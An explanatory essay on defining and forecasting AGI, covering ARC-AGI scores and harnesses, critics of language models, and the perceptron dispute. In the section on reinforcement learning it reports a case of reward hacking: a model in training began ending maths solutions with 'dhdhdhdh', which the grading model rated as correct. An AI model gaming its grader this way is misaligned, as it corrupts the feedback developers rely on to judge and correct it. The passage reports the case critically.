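Agent A ranks first on one machine and agent B on the other, although neither agent has changed. The reason may be only that the second machine has a built-in command for dealing cards.

Legg and Hutter say that complexity is "nearly independent" of the reference machine. One machine can imitate another by running an extra program of fixed length, which they expect to be short for any reasonable machine. A few extra bits matter little to a program a million bits long, but the environments with the shortest programs dominate the total. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so a ten-bit difference can change that weight about a thousandfold. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial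 Superintelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition.

If A earned more than B in all three environments, no choice of weights could rank B above A. Realists can therefore call one system more intelligent than another whenever it does better at everything. Pluralists have a stronger case when each system is better at something, as is true of people and current AI systems.

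Even someone who accepts the weights cannot use the formula to predict when AGI will arrive. Legg and Hutter point out that no program can calculate K in general. Researchers can therefore only approximate the measure, and in practice they have to choose a limited set of tasks.

### Skill and the speed of learning it

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet says he thinks it is a mistake to measure intelligence by performance. He calls skill "merely the output of the process of intelligence". A designer can give a system almost any amount of skill by building in enough knowledge or letting it practise without limit. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, owed its skill at Go to millions of practice games.

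Chollet instead defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. The comparison has to take account of three things:

- priors, meaning what the system knows at the start
- experience, meaning how much practice it gets
- generalisation difficulty, meaning how far the new tasks differ from what it has met before

If two players with the same background reach the same standard at an unfamiliar board game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by this definition.

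The idea that intelligence is an ability to learn has a long history in psychology. Legg and Hutter quote an older definition of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. A child adapts quickly but can do much less. A forecaster who defines AGI by the work it can do is predicting when AI will have something like the adult's abilities, while Chollet wants to measure an ability to learn like the child's.

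Chollet also thinks that intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, and that researchers should compare general AI with people. This avoids weighing infinitely many environments, but someone still has to choose the tasks.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them, while tests based on Chollet's definition may be so narrow that they measure a talent for one kind of puzzle.

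### Two readings of GPT-4

In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on early experiments with GPT-4. They called the model "an early (yet still incomplete) version" of AGI because it did well in many fields. Oldenburg and colleagues read this as a realist argument, in which success across fields indicates one underlying capacity. Bubeck and colleagues attributed GPT-4's weakness at planning to a missing component that further training might supply.

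Oldenburg and colleagues contrast this with Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think*, which they say criticises the claims in *Sparks*. But Mitchell's paper came out in 2021, two years before *Sparks*, so it could not have been a response. She was objecting to the first-step fallacy, which Dreyfus had found in early AI and she saw again in claims about Deep Blue and GPT-2. She warned that an unexpected obstacle could always lie between a narrow success and general intelligence.

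The same division affects how people read scaling curves, which show a language model's prediction error falling smoothly as the model grows. Realists see a system getting closer to a universal way of thinking, especially when it improves at many subjects at once. Pluralists answer that the training text contains patterns from all those subjects, so a model can improve at each without having any general capacity. They add that people chose the tests, so rising scores may show only that developers have become good at raising them.

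The curves cannot show which view is right, because both sides expect them. A better test is how well a model does at work for which it has had little data or practice. If there is one general capacity, improvement in mathematics and programming should carry over to such work, but if there are only separate skills, developers will have to train each one.

So far there is evidence for both. Models can now complete much longer tasks than GPT-4 could, so GPT-4's weakness at planning was at least partly an engineering problem, as Bubeck and colleagues expected. But *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, argues that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where training can give them exact feedback on whether an answer is right. It says that people's reasoning is not limited by their knowledge of a field.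 That overestimates people, since even chess masters depend on thousands of learned patterns. But if the claim about models is correct, it supports the pluralists, even though Oldenburg and colleagues class the foundation's tests as realist.

### What a date for AGI could mean

Realists think AGI arrives when a machine passes the human point on a scale, and that people can try to predict when this will happen. Strict pluralists don't think there is such a point, so they can only forecast when machines will be able to do particular tasks.

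Pluralists can still make sense of an AGI forecast if it lists what machines must be able to do. Suppose machines learn to do five jobs, in 2027, 2028, 2030, 2036 and 2055. They can do most of the jobs by 2030 and all of them by 2055, so choosing "all" instead of "most" moves the forecast by 25 years. Real forecasts are just as sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

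The two views also suggest different gaps between the dates at which AI will acquire each skill. If one capacity lies behind every skill, the dates should be close together, and early success in many fields suggests that the rest will follow soon. If the skills are separate, the last dates could be decades after the first. Language models somewhat support the realists' view, because a single model now does many kinds of work, whereas pluralists in the rubric prefer a specialised model for each kind of task. This does not show that a single model will soon do everything else.

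### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how well a system learns something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use basic notions such as objects and symmetry, and don't involve language.

In a 2020 competition, the winning program solved about 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024, systems that trained further while taking the test reached 53.5%. Language models that answered without reasoning first did poorly however large they were, so this was one of the few tests on which scaling alone did not produce high scores. Models that reasoned at length later did much better.

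However, *ARC-AGI-3* presents evidence that frontier models had seen a lot of ARC material in training. Google's Gemini 3 received grids of numbers and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green. The puzzles do use that colour code, but the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor the test. The foundation suspects that models had been trained, perhaps unintentionally, on enough similar puzzles that they had to adapt much less during the test.

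Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) also shows what practice can do. The technology company trained a network about a thousandth the size of Chinchilla on ARC data alone, and reports that it solved about 76% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and scored about 17% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Few people would call this network generally intelligent, and Chollet's definition would also exclude it, because it discounts skill that comes from heavy practice. But an ARC score alone does not show how much practice a system has had.

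The third test, which the foundation released in March 2026, consists of simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the aim. A system's score for a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a human player:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

The rules limit the credit for beating the human figure. They also give later levels more weight, so that in a five-level game the fifth level counts five times as much as the first.

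A system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. One that matches a person on the first three levels and fails the last two scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. A system that never finishes a game can therefore outscore one that finishes every game. Someone who cared more about finishing could reasonably choose other weights and reverse the ranking, as in the toy case.

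The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

### From 0.5% to 99.9% in six months

At first, no leading model reached 1%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the original scores, with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first at 0.37% and Claude Opus 4.6 at 0.25%. The foundation then changed the human standard from the second-best of ten players to roughly the middle of those who finished a level. In its April revision, Opus moved ahead with 0.50%, and Gemini had 0.40%. These gaps are too small to show much about the models.

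The scores also depended on the harness, the software that controls which information a model receives and keeps. In July, OpenAI reported that the official harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised older material, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

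In September the foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on 55 games that it keeps private. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* includes these scores:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for this. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% on the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness. The fair comparison, with both models on the standard harness, is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large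 rise.

The 62.7% score is better for comparing models, and the 99.9% score is better for judging what people can do with Astra. The Provider Adapter, which produced the higher score, lets the system remember its own thinking from one move to the next, as human players do. It gives no strategies for particular games, unlike a harness that researchers at Duke University built earlier in the year. That harness raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game and left it at 0% on another.

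Realists may infer that a general-purpose system can now learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as efficiently as people. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra took fewer actions than the human standard on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

The 99.9% score on these games does not establish that AGI has arrived. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, but these games have fixed rules and definite goals. According to TNW, OpenAI declared the AGI era based on that score, but ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI".

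"Efficiently" here also refers only to actions in the game. Astra's best run with the standard harness cost about $475 a game, and its best with the Provider Adapter cost about $342. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. The action count also leaves out what Astra learned in training and what the human players had learned since birth, although Chollet's definition requires a comparison to control for both.

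Pluralists may infer that Astra is good at this kind of game and wait for evidence about other work. TNW reports that in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Astra did better than its predecessor at long knowledge-work tasks but worse at banking support and scientific programming. The size of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may also be misleading. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version of the test as "easy for humans, hard for AI". If designers look for tasks that current AI fails, AI will score very low on a new test at first, and those scores will exaggerate the overall gap between AI and people.

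But anyone who took the 0.5% as a sign of a basic mismatch between machines and human thinking has to explain how the mismatch mostly disappeared in six months. A pluralist can describe any success as mastery of just one more task, and a realist can blame any failure on missing engineering. To test either view, its supporters would have to predict which unfamiliar tasks the next systems will manage.

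### How well the labels fit

Chollet is hard to classify as a realist or a pluralist. Oldenburg and colleagues class his test as realist because it produces a single measure of general intelligence. But The Decoder reports that he rejects scaling as the path to general intelligence, which puts him nearer the pluralists on that question. His view that intelligence depends on a range of tasks also doesn't fit well with a universal scale.

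Mitchell's work raises a similar problem. She helped create ConceptARC, which uses puzzles like Chollet's to test whether a system understands particular concepts. Oldenburg and colleagues list ConceptARC as a pluralist test, so much the same kind of puzzle appears on both sides of their rubric.

Oldenburg and colleagues' definition of realism also combines two beliefs, that intelligence really exists and that it is one thing. Someone could hold the first belief but think there are several real kinds of intelligence. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the beliefs are separable but say they usually go together in AI research. They cite examples from the literature, but these do not show how often a researcher who is realist on one row is realist on the others.

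The row on risk seems especially doubtful. Someone who thinks skills are separate could still fear a machine that was extremely good at just one, such as breaking into computers. A realist who expects AGI in 2100 might worry more about present harms.

The rubric is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a way to sort people into camps. The important questions for forecasts are whether improvement at some tasks carries over to others, which experiments can answer, and how much each task should count, which is partly a choice.

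## What critics say language models lack

Whether improvement at some tasks carries over to others is also central to the current dispute about language models. Hardly any critics still argue that AI shouldn't learn. Richard Sutton said in 2025 that learning and search had "just won the day" over methods built on human knowledge. Even Gary Marcus, who still wants explicit symbols, would use them alongside neural networks. The critics disagree about what a machine should learn from and what its design must include.

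### Sutton and Silver on experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue that developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data that could improve a strong model. They add that imitating people can't teach a machine what nobody knows yet. An AI that had learned to reason from human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. People replaced such ideas by experimenting, and Silver and Sutton think machines must do the same.

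As a remedy, these critics propose an agent that acts over months or years and learns from measured results. A health assistant, for example, could learn from whether the user's sleep and resting heart rate improve rather than from whether an expert liked its advice.

Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Like McCarthy, he defines intelligence by the ability to achieve goals, and he doesn't count predicting the next word as a goal because it changes nothing in the world. He also argues that a conversation gives a language model no information about what it should have said, and that the model's connection strengths don't change when a user's reply differs from what it would have predicted.

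Reinforcement learning does have a way to learn from surprises. In temporal difference learning, which Sutton helped invent, a program keeps an estimate of how well things will turn out and corrects it at every step:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (next estimate − old estimate)

Suppose a chess program gives itself a 0.5 chance of winning, then captures a piece and raises its estimate to 0.7. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate for the earlier position becomes 0.52. The rise also rewards the capture long before the game ends. Sutton thinks the same process could reward the intermediate steps of a ten-year project, such as building a company.

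Sutton expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, which would be another case of the bitter lesson, but he gives no date. Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add experience. Sutton answered that this could work in principle, but that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into that approach.

AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go without human games, supports Sutton. But the example he and Silver chose from mathematics, DeepMind's AlphaProof, supports Patel. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and then generated 100 million more through experience.

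In *Andrej Karpathy*, another of Patel's interviews, Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes an early project there to train agents to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Without a language model to start from, the agents stumbled around and earned too few rewards to learn anything. Developers now train such agents on top of language models, with much better results. Karpathy also points out that animals don't start from nothing either, since a zebra can run within minutes of its birth. He regards training on text as a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

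Patel also raised Joseph Henrich's argument that people must imitate their elders to learn skills nobody could work out alone. Sutton accepted this but called imitation a small addition to trial and error. He said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence. That is hard to reconcile with the evidence on culture, since squirrels also learn by trial and error but have accumulated no technology.

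### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun also thinks text is the wrong main source for AI to learn from, but he emphasizes predicting the physical world more than rewards. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026) reports that he called language models "not a viable path" to human-like intelligence in a Paris lecture that September. He had already told an audience at Brown University that they "fool us into thinking they are smart" by handling language well, according to the university's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

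In French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun grants that language models are superhuman at translation and some coding. But French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him as calling them "completely useless" for signals such as video or industrial sensor data. He thinks this explains why nobody has a domestic robot or a car that can drive itself anywhere.

LeCun often supports his case by comparing amounts of data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the child has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes. A language model that trains on 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each gets almost the same amount. A person reading eight hours a day would need about half a million years to read that much text. Counting bytes is a poor measure of what there is to learn, however, because one moment of vision looks much like the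 next. People born blind also come to understand the world, but they still learn by touching things and moving around, so their case doesn't show that text is enough.

His proposed remedy is a world model, meaning a network that predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. His version, the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), works roughly like this:

1. A network called an encoder turns a video frame into a list of numbers that describes it.
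2. Another network, the predictor, takes these numbers and an action, such as pushing a cup to the left, and predicts the numbers for a later frame.
3. The encoder processes the frame that actually follows, and training reduces the gap between the predicted numbers and the real ones.
4. To plan, the system tries out actions in the predictor and chooses the one whose result comes closest to its goal.

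JEPA predicts a description rather than every pixel, so it can ignore details such as how each leaf on a tree will move. But the encoder could give every frame the same numbers, which would make the predictions perfectly accurate but useless. Designers therefore have to add a training rule that keeps the descriptions varied.

LeCun has also argued that language models must fail on long answers because they produce one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of leading the answer astray, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

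P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token had a 0.1% chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. Patel has described seeing models stop partway through a problem, write that their approach is wrong and try another. If a model corrected 99% of its errors, its 10,000-token answers would be right about 90% of the time.

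In Shaastra's *The future of AI is not LLMs*, LeCun objects that language models do a fixed amount of computation between input and output. The amount is fixed for each token, but a model can write more tokens for a harder problem. Silver and Sutton themselves note that a language model that adds to its own text can in principle carry out any algorithm.

LeCun expects machines to surpass people eventually, but he said in Paris that it wouldn't happen within three years. His company, AMI, raised $1.03 billion to build world models, his alternative to language models, according to *L'ancien directeur de l'IA chez Meta, Yann LeCun, lève 1 milliard $*. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve* (Cadot, 2026) reports a study from late October in which LeCun and Randall Balestriero claim that a small model formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If others can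 repeat the result, it would support his view that size is the wrong thing to pursue, but a better picture of the world would still have to lead to better robots or plans.

Fortune (2026) described both LeCun and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as doubting that language models lead to human-level intelligence. Hassabis's remark that current systems are "nowhere near" it is a weaker claim, because language models could be far from human-level intelligence now and still lead to it.

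### Marcus on symbols

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made much the same diagnosis since before language models existed. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued that people use variables, placeholders that can stand for anything, and that ordinary neural networks lack them. He illustrated this with a network that learned to copy binary numbers. Its training examples were all even, so they all ended in 0:

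- 0010 → 0010
- 0100 → 0100
- 1010 → 1010

A network trained to copy binary numbers that all ended in 0 copied 1111 as 1110, while anyone who sees the same examples will answer 1111. Each of the network's output units learned separately, and the last one had been trained only on cases where the right answer was 0. A symbolic program would avoid the mistake with a single rule, "output = x", that works for any x.

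Language models copy unfamiliar strings fairly well because the transformer can look back at earlier tokens and reuse them. A better network design handled this example without any hand-written rule. Marcus could answer that this mechanism is a partial substitute for a variable, and that the underlying weakness still shows up in long, exact tasks.

He found support in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, which tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi, the puzzle that the General Problem Solver handled in the 1950s. The models did well with a few discs but failed almost completely by about ten discs, and solving the puzzle with ten takes 1,023 moves. Critics of the paper replied that the test required the models to write out every move, and that a person without paper would do badly too. Models could write a program that solves the puzzle when they were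 asked for that instead.

### A prover that is half learned

Marcus's remedy is a hybrid, or neuro-symbolic, system that combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. AlphaProof is a clear example. Suppose it has to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. Lean, the language for computer-checked proofs, holds the exact problem: given that a and b are even, show that a + b is even.
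2. The neural network suggests writing a as 2k and b as 2m. Lean confirms that the definition of "even" allows this, and returns what remains to be shown: that some whole number c makes 2k + 2m equal to 2c.
3. The network suggests c = k. Lean can't make the two sides equal, so it rejects the step.
4. The network suggests c = k + m. The two sides now match, and Lean accepts the proof.
5. Training makes the network more likely to suggest steps like the successful ones in future.

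The network has learned which steps are worth trying. The problem statement, the rules and the verdict from Lean, the proof checker, are all symbolic, and people wrote the rules. Lean would have to search blindly without the network, and would face the combinatorial explosion that defeated early symbolic programs. Lean's checking is needed because the network could produce a convincing argument that contains an error.

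AlphaGeometry, a related DeepMind program for geometry, combines a symbolic part with a language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) reports that the symbolic part alone solved 14 of 30 competition problems and that adding the language model raised this to 25.

These results support Marcus's claim that symbolic tools make learned systems more reliable. So does OpenAI's withdrawal of three mathematical manuscripts over a sign error, which a proof checker would have caught. But Marcus also expected networks to need symbols to reason well at all, and the evidence supports this less. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's success, language models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without Lean.

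Language models that run code also support both sides. The software that runs a program is as symbolic as anything Newell and Simon built. But the model learned to write the program from data, without anyone entering the relevant knowledge by hand as Lenat's team did. Advocates of scaling can therefore treat code as one more tool that a larger model uses better. Researchers could test the two views by taking the tools away and seeing whether the model's remaining errors shrink as it gets larger. If they don't, Marcus is right that the symbolic part is essential.

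### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, was one of the people most responsible for scaling. In November 2025 he told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He described a model that fixes one bug and introduces another, then brings back the first when the user complains about the second.

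Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Another student practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, but developers train models like the first. Sutskever suspects that developers choose practice tasks partly because the tasks resemble well-known tests. This would explain why models score so well on tests but have had less effect on the economy than their scores suggest.

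Evolution might explain why a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, since our ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. It can't easily explain why people learn mathematics and programming so well, because neither existed until recently. Sutskever infers that people have a better general method of learning than language models do.

He thinks part of the remedy may be a better value function, the running estimate in Sutton's chess example. He says a model may now take thousands of steps before anyone grades its answer, and a value function could show much earlier that an approach was failing. But he thinks this would mainly save computation, and that poor generalisation is the deeper problem. He has ideas about how to solve it but won't discuss them publicly, so outsiders can't judge them, as with Yudkowsky's unpublished ideas for AGI.

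Sutskever describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow. He thinks a hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but wouldn't transform everything. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, a hundredfold increase will take about 3.3 years, so this is hard to test before 2029. He estimates that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

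### Karpathy on reasoning without memory

Karpathy thinks language models retain too much knowledge from their training text. Training also teaches them ways of solving problems, but he suspects they rely on the knowledge when they should be thinking. He says a model can sometimes recite an entire random sequence after one or two passes over it. People can't do this, so they have to look for patterns.

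He would like developers to extract a "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up most facts. The largest models have about a trillion parameters, but he guesses that a good core would need only a billion. Much of the text on the internet is rubbish, and he thinks models are so large mainly because they have to store it. Patel thought even a billion might be too many, since OpenAI's open model with 20 billion parameters already outperforms the original GPT-4, which reportedly had over a trillion.

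This is the distinction between architecture and content again, and Lenat would have objected that thinking depends on content. Karpathy partly agrees, since he would leave the core some basic knowledge so that it doesn't have to look everything up. Nobody knows how much knowledge it would need. If good judgement in medicine, for example, depends on thousands of remembered cases, a small core will reason badly about medicine even if it reasons well in general.

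His forecast concerns agents that a company could employ like an intern. Existing agents lacked intelligence, skill with computers and the ability to remember what someone told them, and he expected these problems to take about a decade to fix. He based that figure on intuition from some 15 years in the field. Fortune (2025) reported the forecast as a claim that AGI was at least a decade away, which sounds more pessimistic than his remarks about agents.

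### How the predictions turned out

The table gives the critics' best-known predictions from before 2026. They are not a random sample, because people tend to repeat the boldest ones.

| Critic and date | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun, January 2022 | Even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn that an object on a table moves with the table: "it's never going to learn about this" | Wrong. Language models were answering such questions by 2023 |
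| Marcus, March 2022 | "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" (an article's title) | Wrong about progress in general, though models went on inventing facts |
| Marcus, 2022 | In 2029 AI will not be able to turn "arbitrary proofs in the mathematical literature" into a form that a computer can check | Not yet due, but looks doubtful after the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will make "shake-your-head stupid errors" | Right |
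| LeCun, March 2023 | On errors that build up over long answers: "It's not fixable" | Wrong in practice. Models now complete far longer tasks |
| Marcus, March 2024 | For that year, "No robust solution to hallucinations" | Right |
| Sutskever, December 2024 | "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end" | No date given. A year later he noted that Google seemed to be getting more out of it |
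| LeCun, January 2025 | "within five years, nobody in their right mind would use them anymore", at least as the main part of an AI system | Due in 2030. No sign of it yet |
| Silver and Sutton, April 2025 | "the transition to the era of experience is imminent" | Partly right. Practice with checkable answers now matters a great deal, but agents that learn for years do not yet exist |
| Sutton, September 2025 | "I expect there to be systems that can learn from experience" and outperform language models | No date given. None has done so across a wide range of work |
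| Karpathy, October 2025 | On the faults of agents: "It will take about a decade to work through all of those issues" | Due around 2035. Progress in programming has been faster than that |
| Sutskever, November 2025 | On whether a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything: "I don't think that's true" | Too early to say |
| LeCun, December 2025, quoted by Kim (2025), in *Why LLMs will never get us to AGI* | On reaching superintelligence by training language models further: "It's just never going to work" | No date given |

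The critics' least accurate predictions were that language models would never acquire a particular ability. LeCun's example of the table may have become easier for models once people wrote about it online, but models also handle new versions of it. Marcus did better when he predicted that a general weakness would persist, though such predictions are easier to get right because a few bad errors are enough to confirm them.

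Karpathy wrote in January 2026 that he had gone from writing most of his code himself in November to leaving about 80% of it to agents in December. But programming is only one of the jobs he had in mind, and its results are unusually easy to check.

### What reinforcement learning and tools already supply

Defenders reply that developers have already added much of what the critics want. A model that practises on mathematics problems has a goal, a right answer and a reward, which Sutton had said were missing. When Patel pointed this out, Sutton answered that "math problems are different", because a machine can work out the consequences of a mathematical assumption but has to learn how the physical world behaves. The distinction is fair, but it concedes part of his argument. His paper with Silver describes AlphaProof, and models that run code and observe the results, as early signs of the change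 they want.

Reinforcement learning has also grown beyond a small final step. Sutskever told Patel that companies now use more compute for it than for learning to predict text, but he based this on Twitter posts, which *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) calls a vague and sketchy source.

The method works less well when no computer can check the answer. Developers then often use another language model to grade the work. Karpathy described a case in which a model in training suddenly began to get perfect marks for mathematics. Its solutions started sensibly and then broke off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that the grading model rated as certainly correct. Developers can train the grader to reject this string, but the model in training may then find another that earns full marks. Many jobs have no better grader than this, so practice may improve models much more slowly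 at management, for example, than at programming.

It is harder to give language models the ability to learn on the job. A comment on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* answers that the whole system can keep learning even if the language model inside it doesn't. The model can keep notes and read them before each task. GPT-6 Astra did something like this on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and learned unfamiliar rules without any change to its connection strengths.

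This may not scale to a whole career, judging by Patel's figures for Llama 3, a model from Meta. Its 70 billion parameters hold about 1.1 trillion bits, and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it kept about 0.07 bits per token. While reading text, it uses 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, about 35 million times as much. A year of an employee's messages and documents might come to 10 million tokens, which would need 3.2 terabytes of working memory. Notes can compress this, but someone or something has to decide what to leave out, which people do without trying.

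The replies also make it harder to say what the critics predicted. A system that learns from text, practises with rewards, runs code and processes video is still a "language model" to most people. If such a system reached human level, Sutton could credit the practice, Marcus the code and LeCun the video, while advocates of scaling credited the compute. Their forecasts are therefore only useful if they specify what result would count against them:

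| Critic | What is missing | Forecast | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton | Goals, and constant learning from experience | Systems that learn mainly from experience overtake those that start from human text | Agents built on language models learn new jobs over months, while systems without human text stay far behind |
| LeCun | A model of the physical world to plan with | Language models do not lead to human-level AI, and nothing surpasses people before late 2029 | A robot that plans mainly with a language model does housework in unfamiliar homes, or AI surpasses people at most cognitive work by then |
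| Marcus | Variables and explicit rules | Neural networks without symbolic parts remain unreliable | A network with no code or proof checker does long, exact tasks almost without error |
| Sutskever | The ability to generalise as people do | A hundredfold increase in scale does not transform AI, and human-like learning takes 5 to 20 years | Present methods with a hundred times the compute learn a new job from as little practice as a person needs |
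| Karpathy | A reasoning core separate from memorised facts | Agents take until about 2035 to work like employees | Companies give agents most office work well before then, or small models with few stored facts keep reasoning badly |

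## How careers and funding shaped the dispute over neural networks

Richard Sutton, Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus each think AI lacks roughly what he has spent his career on. They may have chosen to work on what mattered most, or years of work on one approach may have made it look more important than it is. The history of neural networks offers a way to examine these explanations, because AI researchers largely abandoned the approach in the 1960s and most had returned to it fifty years later.

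### What Minsky and Papert proved

In the late 1950s Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, an early neural network for recognising images. The US Navy funded it and announced it to the press in 1958, and one Oklahoma newspaper ran the headline "Frankenstein Monster Designed by Navy Robot That Thinks". Rosenblatt's best-known critic was Marvin Minsky, who had attended the same New York high school. In *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991), the sociologist Mikel Olazaran reconstructed their dispute from publications, letters and interviews with many of the people involved.

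Rosenblatt's first machine had 400 light sensors in a square grid. Each of its 512 "association units" received signals from at most 40 sensors through fixed connections. An output unit added up their signals, weighted by connection strengths, and fired if the total passed a threshold. Training changed only these last connections, so people call the design a single-layer perceptron. Rosenblatt claimed that if some set of strengths would let the machine do a task, training would find one. Minsky didn't believe this at first, but it turned out to be a theorem. He then began to wonder which tasks the machine couldn't do with any set of strengths.

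The simplest is "exclusive-or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on. Suppose an output unit receives the inputs directly, with strengths w₁ and w₂, and fires if its total is above a threshold t. Each case then puts a condition on the numbers:

| First input | Second input | Right output | Condition | Total with a hidden unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ t | 0 |
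| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ > t | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ > t | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ ≤ t | 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ is above t. The last condition rules this out, so no strengths will work.

The right-hand column shows how to solve this with a "hidden" unit between the inputs and the output. The unit fires only when both inputs are on, and then subtracts 2 from the output unit's total. With both strengths at 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output is right in all four cases. Researchers already knew this in the early 1960s, but they had no good method for training a network to find such settings.

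In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general results. One concerned parity, the problem of telling whether the number of dark points in an image is odd or even. Exclusive-or is the two-point case. To solve parity, a perceptron needs at least one association unit that sees every point, which defeats the purpose of combining many small, local observations.

Another result concerned connectedness, or whether a figure is all in one piece. Suppose each association unit takes input from only a small patch of the image. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that changing either end joins the pieces, but changing both leaves two. No unit takes input from both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the total, whether or not the other is made. Either amount alone must push the total over the threshold for the machine to classify the joined figures correctly.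 Both together push it further over, so the machine wrongly classifies the figure with both changes as a single piece.

### What they only guessed

These results are theorems about single-layer perceptrons, and the later success of neural networks did not overturn them. Minsky and Papert wrote very little about networks with more layers. Near the end of the book they gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile", and said that confirming or rejecting this judgement was an important research problem.

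Minsky and Papert's guess was reasonable at the time. Rosenblatt and others had tried for years to train networks with several layers without finding a reliable method. But Minsky and Papert acknowledged that they had no proof.

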